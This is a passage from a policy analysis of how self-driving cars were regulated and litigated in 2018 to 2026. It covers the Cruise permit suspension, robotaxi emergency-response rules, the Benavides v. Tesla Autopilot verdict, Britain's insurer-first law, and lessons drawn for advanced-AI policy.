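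A bad connection also can't explain why Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it filed with NHTSA on October 3 and October 11. A paralegal submitted the second report, and nobody had told the paralegal to include the dragging. In 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

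### The suspension and the end of Cruise

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise then paused its cars nationwide, including in states that did not issue permits.

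The fines were small. CPUC charged Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it had withheld a full account (Claims Journal (2024)). NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 imposed $1.5 million and required regular reports on Cruise's mileage in each ZIP code, software changes and traffic violations. The criminal case added a $500,000 fine.

On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, and expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. The three fines together came to less than one day of those savings. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition, and did not mention the permits. That explanation is plausible, but Cruise had by then gone almost fourteen months without permission to run driverless cars in California while Waymo kept expanding, and the suspension probably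 made the business look much worse.

### What the permits made possible

A state that doesn't require permits can still intervene. Arizona's governor halted Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash. Cruise's software could also have been fixed without California's permits, because NHTSA opened its own investigation in October 2023 and Cruise recalled 950 driving systems in November.

The permit reduced how much the state had to prove. Showing that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers would have taken millions of miles of data, but the DMV could suspend a permit for misrepresenting safety information alone. It acted 11 days after it received the full video. Cruise then had to satisfy the department before its cars could return, so any delay hurt the company. Texas would have needed some other legal basis for keeping the cars off the road.

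Regulators can also use permits to collect information. The committee's briefing reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. This is consistent with crash data suggesting that about half of Waymo's miles are driven without passengers. However, companies could claim that data in their reports to the CPUC was confidential, and San Francisco complained in 2023 that it could see only redacted versions.

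The permits did not prevent the crash. The DMV had approved the car to drive at any hour in all parts of San Francisco, and CPUC treated that approval as sufficient. Cruise argued that the city should police traffic problems, but the only power it mentioned was that local officials could cite its cars for non-moving violations. Hind (2024), an academic who advised on British policy, recommends putting vehicles and taxi licensing under one regulator to avoid this "dance" between agencies. A single agency could not have referred the city elsewhere, but it might still have approved the service, since CPUC's own rules contained no measure of performance.

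### Texas and California change their rules

Texas ended its hands-off approach in 2025 with a law that requires companies to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department before they run driverless vehicles commercially. The department can suspend that authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. The law doesn't make it much harder to start service, because companies still largely vouch for their own vehicles when they apply.

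California moved towards finer control. From 2018 to 2026, its DMV acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. A Pony.ai test car had hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. Under rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, the DMV can cut a company's fleet, restrict its hours or area, or bar it from driving in certain weather. With these powers, it could have ordered Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023 instead of having to negotiate the cut.

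The new rules also require companies to move through the stages in order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can deploy ordinary cars. It must also submit a safety case.

The mileage requirement will catch only very bad systems. According to the figures Kalra and Paddock used, drivers average about 526,000 miles between reported crashes. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a better than even chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported crash. The DMV will have to catch most unsafe systems by reviewing their safety cases, which it can do only if it has engineers who can find the weak points.

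The reporting rules improved more clearly. Companies no longer have to file a potentially misleading yearly count of how often the self-driving system switched off, and must instead report system failures, stalled vehicles and, during tests, hard braking. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change (Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026)).

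Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty. The company itself forwards it to the DMV, and the committee could not tell what the department would do next. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, said that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company and that keeping a tally might be enough to motivate one (ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*). He thinks the response to the notice is the important part.

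The same rules opened California to driverless trucks. A company must test for 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without, at least 100,000 of each in the state. The trucks may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, and must mostly stay off slow local roads. Teamsters California sued over the rules in August 2026, as Austin Jenkins reported in the Arizona Capitol Times. The union argues that the state did not properly study the economic and human costs, which is mostly an objection to the DMV's procedure. If the union wins, the department might have to redo its analysis, but it could still reach the same decision. The Teamsters have also raised safety concerns, including about what the trucks would do in an emergency.

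### Stalled cars and fire engines

The 2016 federal policy warned firefighters and police that an automated car might have a silent engine and high-voltage equipment, which are hazards for someone approaching a crashed car. Most of the trouble that followed came instead from cars stopping in the street where nobody could move them.

The worst night was December 20, 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark signals better.

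The advisers missed this partly because they were thinking of family cars. If a family car gets stuck at a dark traffic signal, someone inside can usually drive it away. A robotaxi may have nobody inside, and the rest of the fleet runs similar software, so hundreds can get stuck for the same reason on the same evening.

Early advice also considered failure mainly in terms of the car and its passengers. In 2016 NHTSA asked companies what a car would do when something went wrong, and the usual answer was that it would stop or pull over. That is often the safest choice for the people inside, but it can endanger others, as when a car stops in front of a fire station or when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it. California's 2018 rules required a plan for working with the police, but no one had to report how often the cars got in the way.

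Crash rates also don't measure the problem. Waymo's injury record is very good, but if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and delays it, the patient will not appear in the robotaxi's crash data.

California responded with a 2024 law, which its 2026 rules put into practice. From July 1, 2026, companies must answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also mark off an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave. On July 4, many Waymo cars sat idle in San Francisco's heavy holiday traffic and made it worse.

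Lurie then took the issue to Congress, although, as DiFeliciantonio pointed out, he had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city. He backed the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced that month. The bill would require a 24-hour hotline, standard instructions for emergency crews, and electronic exclusion zones (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)). Waymo supported the bill. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said the city already had many of these measures, so the bill would mainly help places without them.

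NHTSA wrote to the industry on the same subject that summer. Its letter cannot create a new legal duty, though the agency could follow it with recalls. The bill would create such a duty, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### A city that can write its own permit

San Francisco cannot license robotaxis itself, so it had to persuade state agencies and then Congress. Washington, D.C. has that power, and its council is considering a bill with permits, fleet caps and a mileage tax. The bill would give the city most of the tools that San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission to use in 2023.

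Charles Allen, the council member who wrote the bill, sees an advantage in being a "second mover" that can learn from other cities, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. At a hearing on July 13, 2026, some disabled residents supported the bill because human drivers sometimes refuse passengers with guide dogs. Others worried that without explicit requirements, the cars would be no more accessible than today's ride-hailing services. Accessibility for disabled people rarely came up in the advice of 2012 to 2016, which was mostly about safety and liability.

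If Waymo's injury record holds up in Washington, each trip that a cap shifts from Waymo to a human driver will be somewhat more dangerous. A cap that rises as the company meets published targets for reducing stalled cars would reduce that danger. San Francisco proposed something similar.

### Verdicts on permits and cities

In 2016 the Department of Transportation advised states to name a lead agency and require companies to apply before testing. That advice held up when states extended it to driverless service, in that permits gave them a way to stop a company. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road within weeks of a 2023 crash, and Texas later gave itself a similar power. Permits also did not drive the industry out of California, where Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month by September 2025. Whether permits for driverless service prevent crashes is still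 untested, as it was for testing permits.

In 2013, NHTSA advised that any self-driving car used by the public should have a specially licensed driver in the driver's seat. That advice is now out of date, because robotaxis no longer need anyone in that seat and the states where they run have dropped the requirement.

The advice to leave cities out was mostly implicit. None of the main recommendations of the period gave cities a role in licensing, and the Department's model assigned it to a single state agency. That arrangement failed as a way to learn about problems. When San Francisco reported stalled cars and blocked fire crews in 2022, the state had no performance measure to judge the reports against. California has since given local emergency officials some direct control over where the cars go. City-issued permits remain untested, and Washington may be the first large city to try them.

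## 2018 to 2026: who pays when an automated car crashes

Permits let a state take dangerous cars off the road, but they don't compensate people those cars have already hit. An insurer or a court has to decide who pays the medical bills. Americans spent roughly $157 billion on car insurance in 2009, according to RAND, under a system that nearly always holds a driver responsible. Some early advisers thought that blame would shift to manufacturers once software did the driving, and that the resulting lawsuits could keep the cars off the market.

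### How crash claims work

A driver who hurts someone by driving carelessly owes damages for negligence. Insurance adjusters settle most of these claims without a lawsuit, using rules of thumb such as blaming the driver who hit the other car from behind. In 2014, twelve states used no-fault insurance instead and let injured people sue the other driver only if their injuries were serious enough.

Product liability claims are slower and more expensive because the injured person has to show the product was defective. A car has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, and a warning defect if the maker didn't tell buyers about a hidden danger. In design and warning cases, many courts ask whether the maker's choices were reasonable.

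Automation moves crash claims from negligence to product liability. Suppose a man uses an automated driving system exactly as the manual instructs, and it runs into the car ahead. He wasn't careless, so the woman in that car may have no negligence claim against him. She would have to sue the manufacturer and hire engineers to prove a defect, over damage that an insurance adjuster might otherwise have settled by phone.

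### The early dispute

Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor made the pessimistic case in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012). In a passage that RAND quotes, they warned that manufacturers' liability "may be prohibitive of further development" even if the cars were safer overall. Suppose human drivers cause 100 crashes and automated cars would cause only 20. There would be 80 fewer crashes, but a manufacturer that used to pay for none would now pay for 20, and might reasonably decide not to sell the cars.

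RAND agreed that this could happen but doubted it would be a serious obstacle. A manufacturer that pays for crashes can raise the price of its cars, and owners should pay less for insurance. Manufacturers could also buy insurance against the risk, as one person in the industry told the researchers. RAND therefore advised lawmakers not to intervene yet. It noted, however, that uncertainty about liability might delay the cars, but courts could resolve that uncertainty only after the cars were in use and had hurt someone.

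Law professor David Vladeck was less confident than Villasenor that courts could apply existing law. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), he argued that when nobody can explain why an automated car crashed, the maker should be strictly liable, meaning it pays even without proof of fault. He thought it unfair to make an injured person find a flaw that the machine's own engineers could not.

Two later proposals were more detailed. Mark Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) kept ordinary injury law but proposed federal rules to specify what it required. A company that had tested its cars properly and told buyers how risky they were would not be liable when a car crashed while working as intended. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin's *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019) proposed replacing injury suits once highly automated cars made up a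 quarter of registered vehicles. Manufacturers would then pay for every injury that arose from the operation of their cars, much as employers pay for injuries at work. By then, Britain had passed a law that makes insurers pay first.

| Approach | Who pays the injured person | What that person has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US law (Villasenor, RAND) | The driver or the maker | Careless driving, or a defect |
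| Vladeck | The maker, when nobody can explain the crash | That the car caused the crash |
| Geistfeld | The maker, if it failed to test the car or disclose the risk | That failure, or another defect |
| Abraham and Rabin | The maker | That the injury arose from the car's operation |
| Britain's 2018 law | The car's insurer, which can recover the money from the maker | That the car caused the crash while driving itself |

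### Brakes that work 80 percent of the time

The dispute over existing law depends largely on how courts decide whether a design is defective. RAND gave the example of automatic brakes that prevent a crash 80 percent of the time and otherwise make no difference.

Suppose a manufacturer's cars would have 1,000 crashes of the kind these brakes are designed to prevent. If the manufacturer installs the brakes, they prevent 800 of those crashes, and the people hurt in the other 200 can sue because the brakes failed. If it leaves the brakes out, it has little to fear from any of the 1,000, since suits over missing safety technology have had only mixed success.

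RAND thought the victims could plausibly claim a manufacturing defect because the brakes had not worked as designed. That label seems wrong, because a system that its engineers expect to miss one crash in five has not been built incorrectly when it misses one. The victims would do better to claim a design defect, for which courts have two main tests.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. A buyer of a car with "automatic braking" might expect the brakes to work every time, and the manufacturer could then lose all 200 suits. RAND warned that people might expect too much of automated cars, so this test could be expensive for manufacturers.

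The risk-utility test is the weighing of dangers against benefits that Villasenor had in mind, and its outcome often depends on whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. Suppose a better sensor would raise the success rate from 80 to 90 percent, preventing another 100 crashes that would cost an average of $30,000 each. The sensor would prevent $3 million in harm. If it cost $20 a car, or $2 million for the whole fleet, the manufacturer should have fitted it. If it cost $50 a car, or $5 million, leaving it out would be reasonable.

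The manufacturer would prefer that the court count the 800 crashes the brakes did prevent, which are worth $24 million at the same value per crash. But a court that accepted this argument would clear the company even if it had refused to pay for the $20 sensor. RAND recognized this danger but still recommended that courts compare automated cars with conventional ones, as part of its general rule that automated cars should be allowed once they are safer than the average driver.

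That comparison is a good way to decide whether to allow a car, but a poor way to decide who pays for a particular crash. A test based on reasonable alternatives lets a company sell an imperfect system but makes it pay if it turned down a cheap improvement. Juries may underestimate how hard the improvement was to make, because another company may be selling it by the time of the trial.

### Settlements before verdicts

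For years the courts had few chances to answer these questions because companies kept settling. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family after the Tempe crash. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, sued General Motors in 2018 over a collision with one of its self-driving test cars in San Francisco, and the company settled that year. Nilsson had alleged negligence, the usual claim against a careless human driver, which did not require him to prove a defect in the software. Cruise later settled with the woman its car had dragged, for a reported $8 million to $12 million.

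A settlement usually gets money to the victim sooner, but it doesn't establish what the law requires. No judge decided whether Uber's one-second braking delay was a defect, or whether Cruise's car should have checked underneath itself before it pulled over. So the catch-22 that RAND described lasted well after the cars were on the road.

Lawsuits over robotaxis can raise questions the early advisers never considered. In 2025 a cyclist sued Waymo in San Francisco, saying a passenger had opened a door into her path. The software had finished driving by then, and the passenger had never been the driver, so the dispute is partly about how far a company must go to protect people outside the car from its passengers.

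Most of the important court cases have instead involved driver assistance, especially Tesla's Autopilot. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion*, a commentary from Marquette University Law School (2025), describes two earlier cases. In one, a man named Huang died when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier while he played a game on his phone, and Tesla settled with his family just before trial. The other was the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

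### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, where the limit was 45, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. She died, and he was severely injured. The case was harder for Tesla than the earlier ones because both victims were bystanders, so the company could not tell the jury that they were to blame for the crash.

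In June 2025 the judge, Beth Bloom, let the case go to trial on two main theories of defect, according to Marquette University Law School. One was that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it could not handle. Tesla's instructions told owners to use it only on divided highways without cross traffic, but McGee was able to switch it on along a two-lane county road with stop signs.

The other theory was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. If McGee took his hands off the wheel and ignored the car's warnings, it switched Autopilot off, which owners called a "strikeout". But he could get Autopilot back by shifting into park and then into drive again. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the victims said a longer wait after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

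The victims also argued at trial that the car should have braked for the Tahoe. Tesla's lawyers replied in the company's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025) that no car in 2019 would have braked automatically for an object off the road. They blamed McGee entirely. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

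On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent (Marquette University Law School, 2025). McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Those figures imply total compensatory damages of about $129 million.

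The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. To do so, it had to find gross negligence, meaning conduct so reckless that it showed a conscious disregard for people's lives. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, the judge also told the jurors to consider Tesla's wealth but not to award a sum that would destroy the company. Tesla was then worth about $1 trillion, so the punitive award was about 0.02 percent of its value.

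The jury's division of fault seems reasonable. Tesla may well be right about the brakes, but the other two theories concerned changes it already had the technology to make. It could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and made drivers wait longer after a strikeout, and its own manual and strikeout records pointed to both problems. The victims' case was weakest on causation, because a driver who was speeding while looking for his phone might have crashed without Autopilot too.

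Drivers sometimes cause these crashes by overriding the system. After a Tesla crashed into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found in 2026 that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). A rule that always made the manufacturer pay would also cover crashes like this one.

### The appeal

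Tesla rejected the victims' offer before the trial to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

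The main legal dispute is over punitive damages. Tesla says that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages and that the Constitution limits them to an amount equal to the compensatory damages. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla has also cited a pre-trial agreement to the threefold cap. Tesla's strongest argument for paying none is *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against the company in 2025. The table shows roughly what Tesla would pay under each outcome.

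| If the appeals court | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds the verdict | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Caps punitive damages at three times compensatory | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Limits punitive damages to the same amount | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| Removes punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
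| Removes them and cuts the rest as Tesla asked | $23 million | None | $23 million |
| Finds that Tesla was not liable | None | None | None |

Tesla's refusal to settle will therefore look wise only if it gets rid of almost all the punitive damages or wins outright.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed Tesla on July 9, 2026, asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the threefold cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, asked the court to strike out the whole punitive award because the jury had found the driver mainly responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Business groups and an insurers' association also filed a brief for Tesla, arguing that the verdict would create a duty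 to add safety features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August.

Their objection has some force, because if juries could always demand features that no carmaker offered, a company could not know in advance what the law required of it. But if following industry custom always protected carmakers from liability, the whole industry could avoid liability by being equally careless.

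Florida lawmakers also considered a 2026 bill that would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driver assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It stalled in a state senate committee in March, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese technology news report that drew on Electrek's coverage.

### Did manufacturers play down what their cars could do?

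RAND made three forecasts about how manufacturers would protect themselves from lawsuits. It predicted that they would probably understate their systems' abilities in advertising, teach buyers about the limits, and make drivers acknowledge those limits before using the technology. This was sensible reasoning, because a jury has less reason to think a car fell short of its owner's expectations if the manufacturer made modest claims about it.

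In a 2016 promotional video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, credited the cars with "superhuman sensors" and predicted that human intervention would soon make them less safe. Judge Bloom cited such statements when she let the jury consider punitive damages (Marquette University Law School). The name Autopilot also became an issue at the trial.

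The same issue came up in a suit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway in 2023. His family alleged that he had believed the car would drive itself. Judge Vince Chhabria found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and ruled that the family could sue over Musk's claim that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury heard the case, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

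Other legal challenges to the marketing have achieved less. California threatened to stop Tesla's sales over its Autopilot marketing, but Tesla avoided the halt, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by drivers who said Tesla had misled them about whether their cars could drive themselves. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court found no proof that every driver in the group had seen the same statement. It did not rule that Tesla's claims were true. The drivers have asked the full court to review the decision (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

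RAND was partly right, though, because Tesla did warn its customers in the manual and in the car. After a fatal crash, the company could cite those warnings in its defense, while the victims' lawyers could cite the video, which had given buyers a different message.

RAND underestimated how much a company could gain by exaggerating. An impressive claim can sell cars immediately, while a verdict may take six years and a judge may reduce it. RAND's guide cited Musk as preferring the idea of an autopilot that a driver switches on to that of a self-driving car. RAND saw the autopilot idea as a way to keep responsibility with the driver, but the name Autopilot became evidence against Tesla.

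### Did they keep blaming the driver?

RAND also correctly forecast that manufacturers would insist that drivers were responsible, both to limit their liability and to keep people alert. Tesla has repeatedly blamed the driver in Autopilot cases, sometimes successfully, and the Benavides jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on McGee.

RAND expected litigation over how cars should monitor a driver who is only supervising, and the Benavides trial dealt with almost exactly that question.

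A robotaxi company cannot use this defense against its passengers, because they are not driving. It can still blame other road users, as Cruise did in October 2023, and Waymo's crash record suggests that robotaxi companies will often have good reason to.

### Did selling rides help companies manage liability?

In the third forecast, RAND drew on Bryant Walker Smith's suggestion that manufacturers might sell automated driving as a service. A company that owned its cars could control how people used them and limit its liability by contract. It could also insure its customers and keep the savings as crashes became rarer.

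Every robotaxi company sells rides, as forecast. A fleet operator can do much of what the Benavides jury thought Tesla should have done. Waymo decides where its cars drive, and its customers can't activate the software on unsuitable roads or override it by pressing the accelerator.

Contracts are less useful. A passenger may agree to arbitration when she signs up for the app, but pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars have not agreed to anything. The best-known victims of automated cars, Herzberg and the woman a Cruise car dragged, were both pedestrians.

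The fleet model also solved a problem that had worried many of the advisers, who expected victims to be caught between a car owner who had not been driving and a manufacturer that denied any defect. When one company develops the software, owns the car and runs the service, the victim has an obvious defendant that can afford to pay. She may still have to argue over whether the car or someone else caused the crash.

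### What the insurance claims show

Insurance records are useful here because they count how often someone asked the company to pay. In the study by Waymo and Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers.

This is strong evidence against the fear that liability would make safe cars unprofitable. A company that pays 11 claims where human drivers' insurers would have paid 104 could save a lot on insurance, even though it must cover every crash its software causes. It can also keep the savings, as RAND predicted.

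The study's main weakness is that it counted claims but not how much they cost. Juries may award far more against a rich technology company than against an ordinary driver, and two injury claims are too few to show whether they do. The figures also cover only Waymo, whose safety record is much better documented than its competitors'. A company with Cruise's record might pay much more for insurance, which would be a useful penalty.

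### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Britain passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act in 2018, before it had any driverless taxis. Under the Act, if an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured. Victims do not have to prove that the car was defective or that a driver was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who was at fault.

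If an automated car turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg, in the United States she might have to prove that the software was defective. Under British law, she would only have to show that the car caused the crash to claim from its insurer, and the insurer and the manufacturer could argue about the software later. The person in the driver's seat can usually claim for injuries too, although ordinary liability insurance does not cover the driver who caused a crash. The insurer can refuse some claims, such as those from an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a critical update.

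This division of work makes sense because an insurer has engineers, lawyers and many similar claims to compare, while the nurse has only one claim and is recovering from a broken leg. It also keeps some pressure on the manufacturer, as long as insurers think it is worth suing to recover their money.

The law covers only cars that the government recognizes as able to drive themselves, so it would not have applied to Autopilot. But if McGee had crashed in Britain, the victim would probably have been compensated more easily, because British drivers must carry unlimited insurance for injuries to other people. She would have received much less than $243 million, though, because British courts award smaller sums and rarely add punitive damages.

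The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 added a requirement that the government authorize a vehicle before it can legally count as self-driving. To be authorized, the vehicle must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. A company is responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. The Act also lets the government restrict marketing that would make people think a car can drive itself when it can't. A similar rule in California or Florida in 2016 might have prevented Tesla from using the name Autopilot there.

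Much of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full system running from the second half of 2027. Part 5 took effect early, on May 15, 2026. It creates permits for automated passenger services and allows trials with or without a safety driver.

On September 3, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London without using the new permits. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so each has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible throughout the trip. The next day, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had finished even the first stage of the permit process in London.

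Local consent may take even longer. The London Assembly Transport Committee's October report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), covers who decides whether to allow the services and what criteria they should use, including road danger, congestion and accessibility. San Francisco's officials had asked for a similar say and been refused.

### Which approach served victims, and which served deployment?

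The American approach did more for deployment. By 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers without a human driver in several American cities, while London's first commercial service still had a human driver in every car. The British insurance law probably did not cause the delay, because a rule that makes insurers pay first gives companies little reason to stay away. The leading companies were American and started near home, and Britain chose to set up an approval system before allowing driverless services.

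American law did less for victims. In August 2026, more than seven years after the crash in Key Largo, Benavides's family and Angulo had settled with McGee, but the larger award against Tesla remained uncertain because the company's appeal was still pending. Many people with smaller injuries would never get that far, because a lawsuit that needs expert witnesses can cost more than the compensation for a broken wrist.

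Lawsuits did reveal some facts that the public might not have learned if an insurer had paid quickly and recovered the money from the manufacturer in a private settlement. The Benavides case brought out McGee's 23 strikeouts and put Tesla's marketing in front of a jury. Britain is relying on its regulators to investigate instead, but they have had no driverless services to practice on.

An American state could adopt the British insurance rule without the British approval system. It could require a robotaxi's insurer to pay injured people first and let the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault, without changing who may run the cars. Judging by Waymo's claims record, this would cost the company little. RAND noted in 2014 that no-fault insurance might become more attractive as drivers did less of the driving. An insurer-first rule would apply much the same idea to robotaxis alone.

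### Verdicts on the liability advice

Marchant and Lindor's fear that liability could stop the technology has not come true so far. Companies deployed robotaxis under ordinary injury law, and Tesla launched its Cybercab a year after losing the Benavides verdict. But Marchant and Lindor's warning was conditional on a large number of cases, and there have been few.

RAND's advice to wait before intervening held up for the same reason, but its forecasts did less well overall. It correctly predicted that manufacturers would keep blaming drivers and that companies would sell rides. Its prediction that manufacturers would understate their systems' abilities failed in Tesla's case, and its idea that contracts would limit companies' liability is untested.

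Villasenor's advice to let the courts adapt held up for driver assistance. Lawyers at the defense firm WSHB noted that the rulings in Benavides relied heavily on existing Florida precedent, so the judge did not need a new body of law. His advice remains untested for driverless cars, because the best-known cases ended in settlements.

Fagnant and Kockelman had urged the government to set liability standards early because they expected uncertainty to discourage investors. That forecast was wrong, since companies invested billions of dollars without such standards. The United States has tested neither their recommendation nor Vladeck's proposal for strict liability.

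## 2023 to 2026: what the record says about advice on advanced AI

Lawmakers deciding what to do about advanced AI face much the same choices that state legislators faced over self-driving cars in 2013. They can write rules now or wait, and they can leave the rules to the states or to Congress. Several writers have looked to self-driving cars for guidance, and two reached nearly opposite conclusions. Events support part of each conclusion.

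### The case that delay cost lives

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that Congress could have saved many lives by passing the automated-vehicle bills of 2017. More than 278,000 people died in American traffic from 2018 to 2024. Thierer, who now works at R Street, a free-market think tank, co-wrote the Mercatus Center's 2014 advice to hold off on regulating the cars. He and Frazier call the objections of safety groups "rubbish" because the states would have stayed free to regulate road safety. They want Congress to avoid the same mistake with AI by barring states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch the leading models.

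The claim about lives can be partly checked. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same cities were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If a federal law had let Waymo's cars drive ten times as far, average human drivers would have been in about 11 fatal crashes over that distance. To prevent even 1 percent of the 278,000 deaths, driverless cars would have had to drive more than 100 billion miles, over 2,000 times as far as Waymo's cars did.

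No statute could have produced that much driving, because the technology was not ready even in Texas, which had welcomed the cars since 2017.

Frazier and Thierer have a stronger case against outdated rules. The foot-brake requirement held back cars without pedals for more than ten years, and California kept heavy automated trucks off its roads until 2026. But the brake rule was federal, so overriding state law would have left it in place. The 2017 bills would, however, also have let NHTSA exempt more cars from it.

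The objections also had some basis. The House bill would have voided state rules on how the cars perform about two years before any federal rule was due. California later took Cruise's driverless cars off the road by suspending the company's state permits. Under the House bill, Cruise could have argued that the suspension unreasonably restricted its cars' performance, and nobody knows whether it would have won.

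The argument for AI also assumes that the new product is already safer than whatever it replaces. No company could show this for driverless cars in 2017, but one could by 2026.

### The case that companies cut corners

Missy Cummings, an engineer, became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argued that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, whose mistakes stay hidden until something triggers them. In March 2023, for example, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from an ordinary bus's dimensions and rejected the laser readings that showed the bus correctly.

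Cummings expected companies to cut corners unless someone supervised them, and thought the federal and state governments had too few people who understood the technology. She wanted agencies to decide where AI systems could safely operate, issue permits accordingly, and pay enough to hire experts. She also called it irresponsible to demand a ban on AI or even a pause.

Much of this held up. Uber had no safety division, and Cruise left out of its reports to NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cummings also warned about cars that stop suddenly when they lose their connection or cannot interpret their surroundings. More than two years later, a power cut stranded Waymo's cars across San Francisco.

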